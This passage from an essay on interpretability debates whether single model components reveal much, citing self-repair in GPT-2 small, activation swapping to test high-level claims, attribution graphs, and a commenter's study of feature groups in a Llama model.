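They also point out that models often behave the same after entire layers are removed, and conclude that single components reveal little. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing one, suggests another explanation. When researchers removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, it still produced the right name, even though the name movers had been supplying it before.

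The main reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott is that high-level claims need to be checked at a lower level, as Olah argued with his dog-head probe. The Spanish passage is an example from a language model, where only the swap showed that the model did not need the J-space label "Spanish" to continue the text.

Researchers can test a high-level claim at a lower level without a complete list of features. Swapping an activation or holding it fixed uses the network's own arithmetic, which is exact, and can refute the claim even if researchers can't interpret the other activations. But these interventions can't show what should replace the claim. For that, researchers need an account of the parts, and attribution graphs provided a satisfying one for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

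The two approaches may also converge. A commenter on the AI Frontiers essay described a study of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in which 13 of 15 features had almost no effect on the model's predictions when removed individually. The commenter then found five groups of features that tend to be active together. Three of these groups had effects two to seven times as large as that of the strongest single feature. The result is small and nobody else appears to have checked it, but it suggests that a useful higher level could be built from features that explain little individually.
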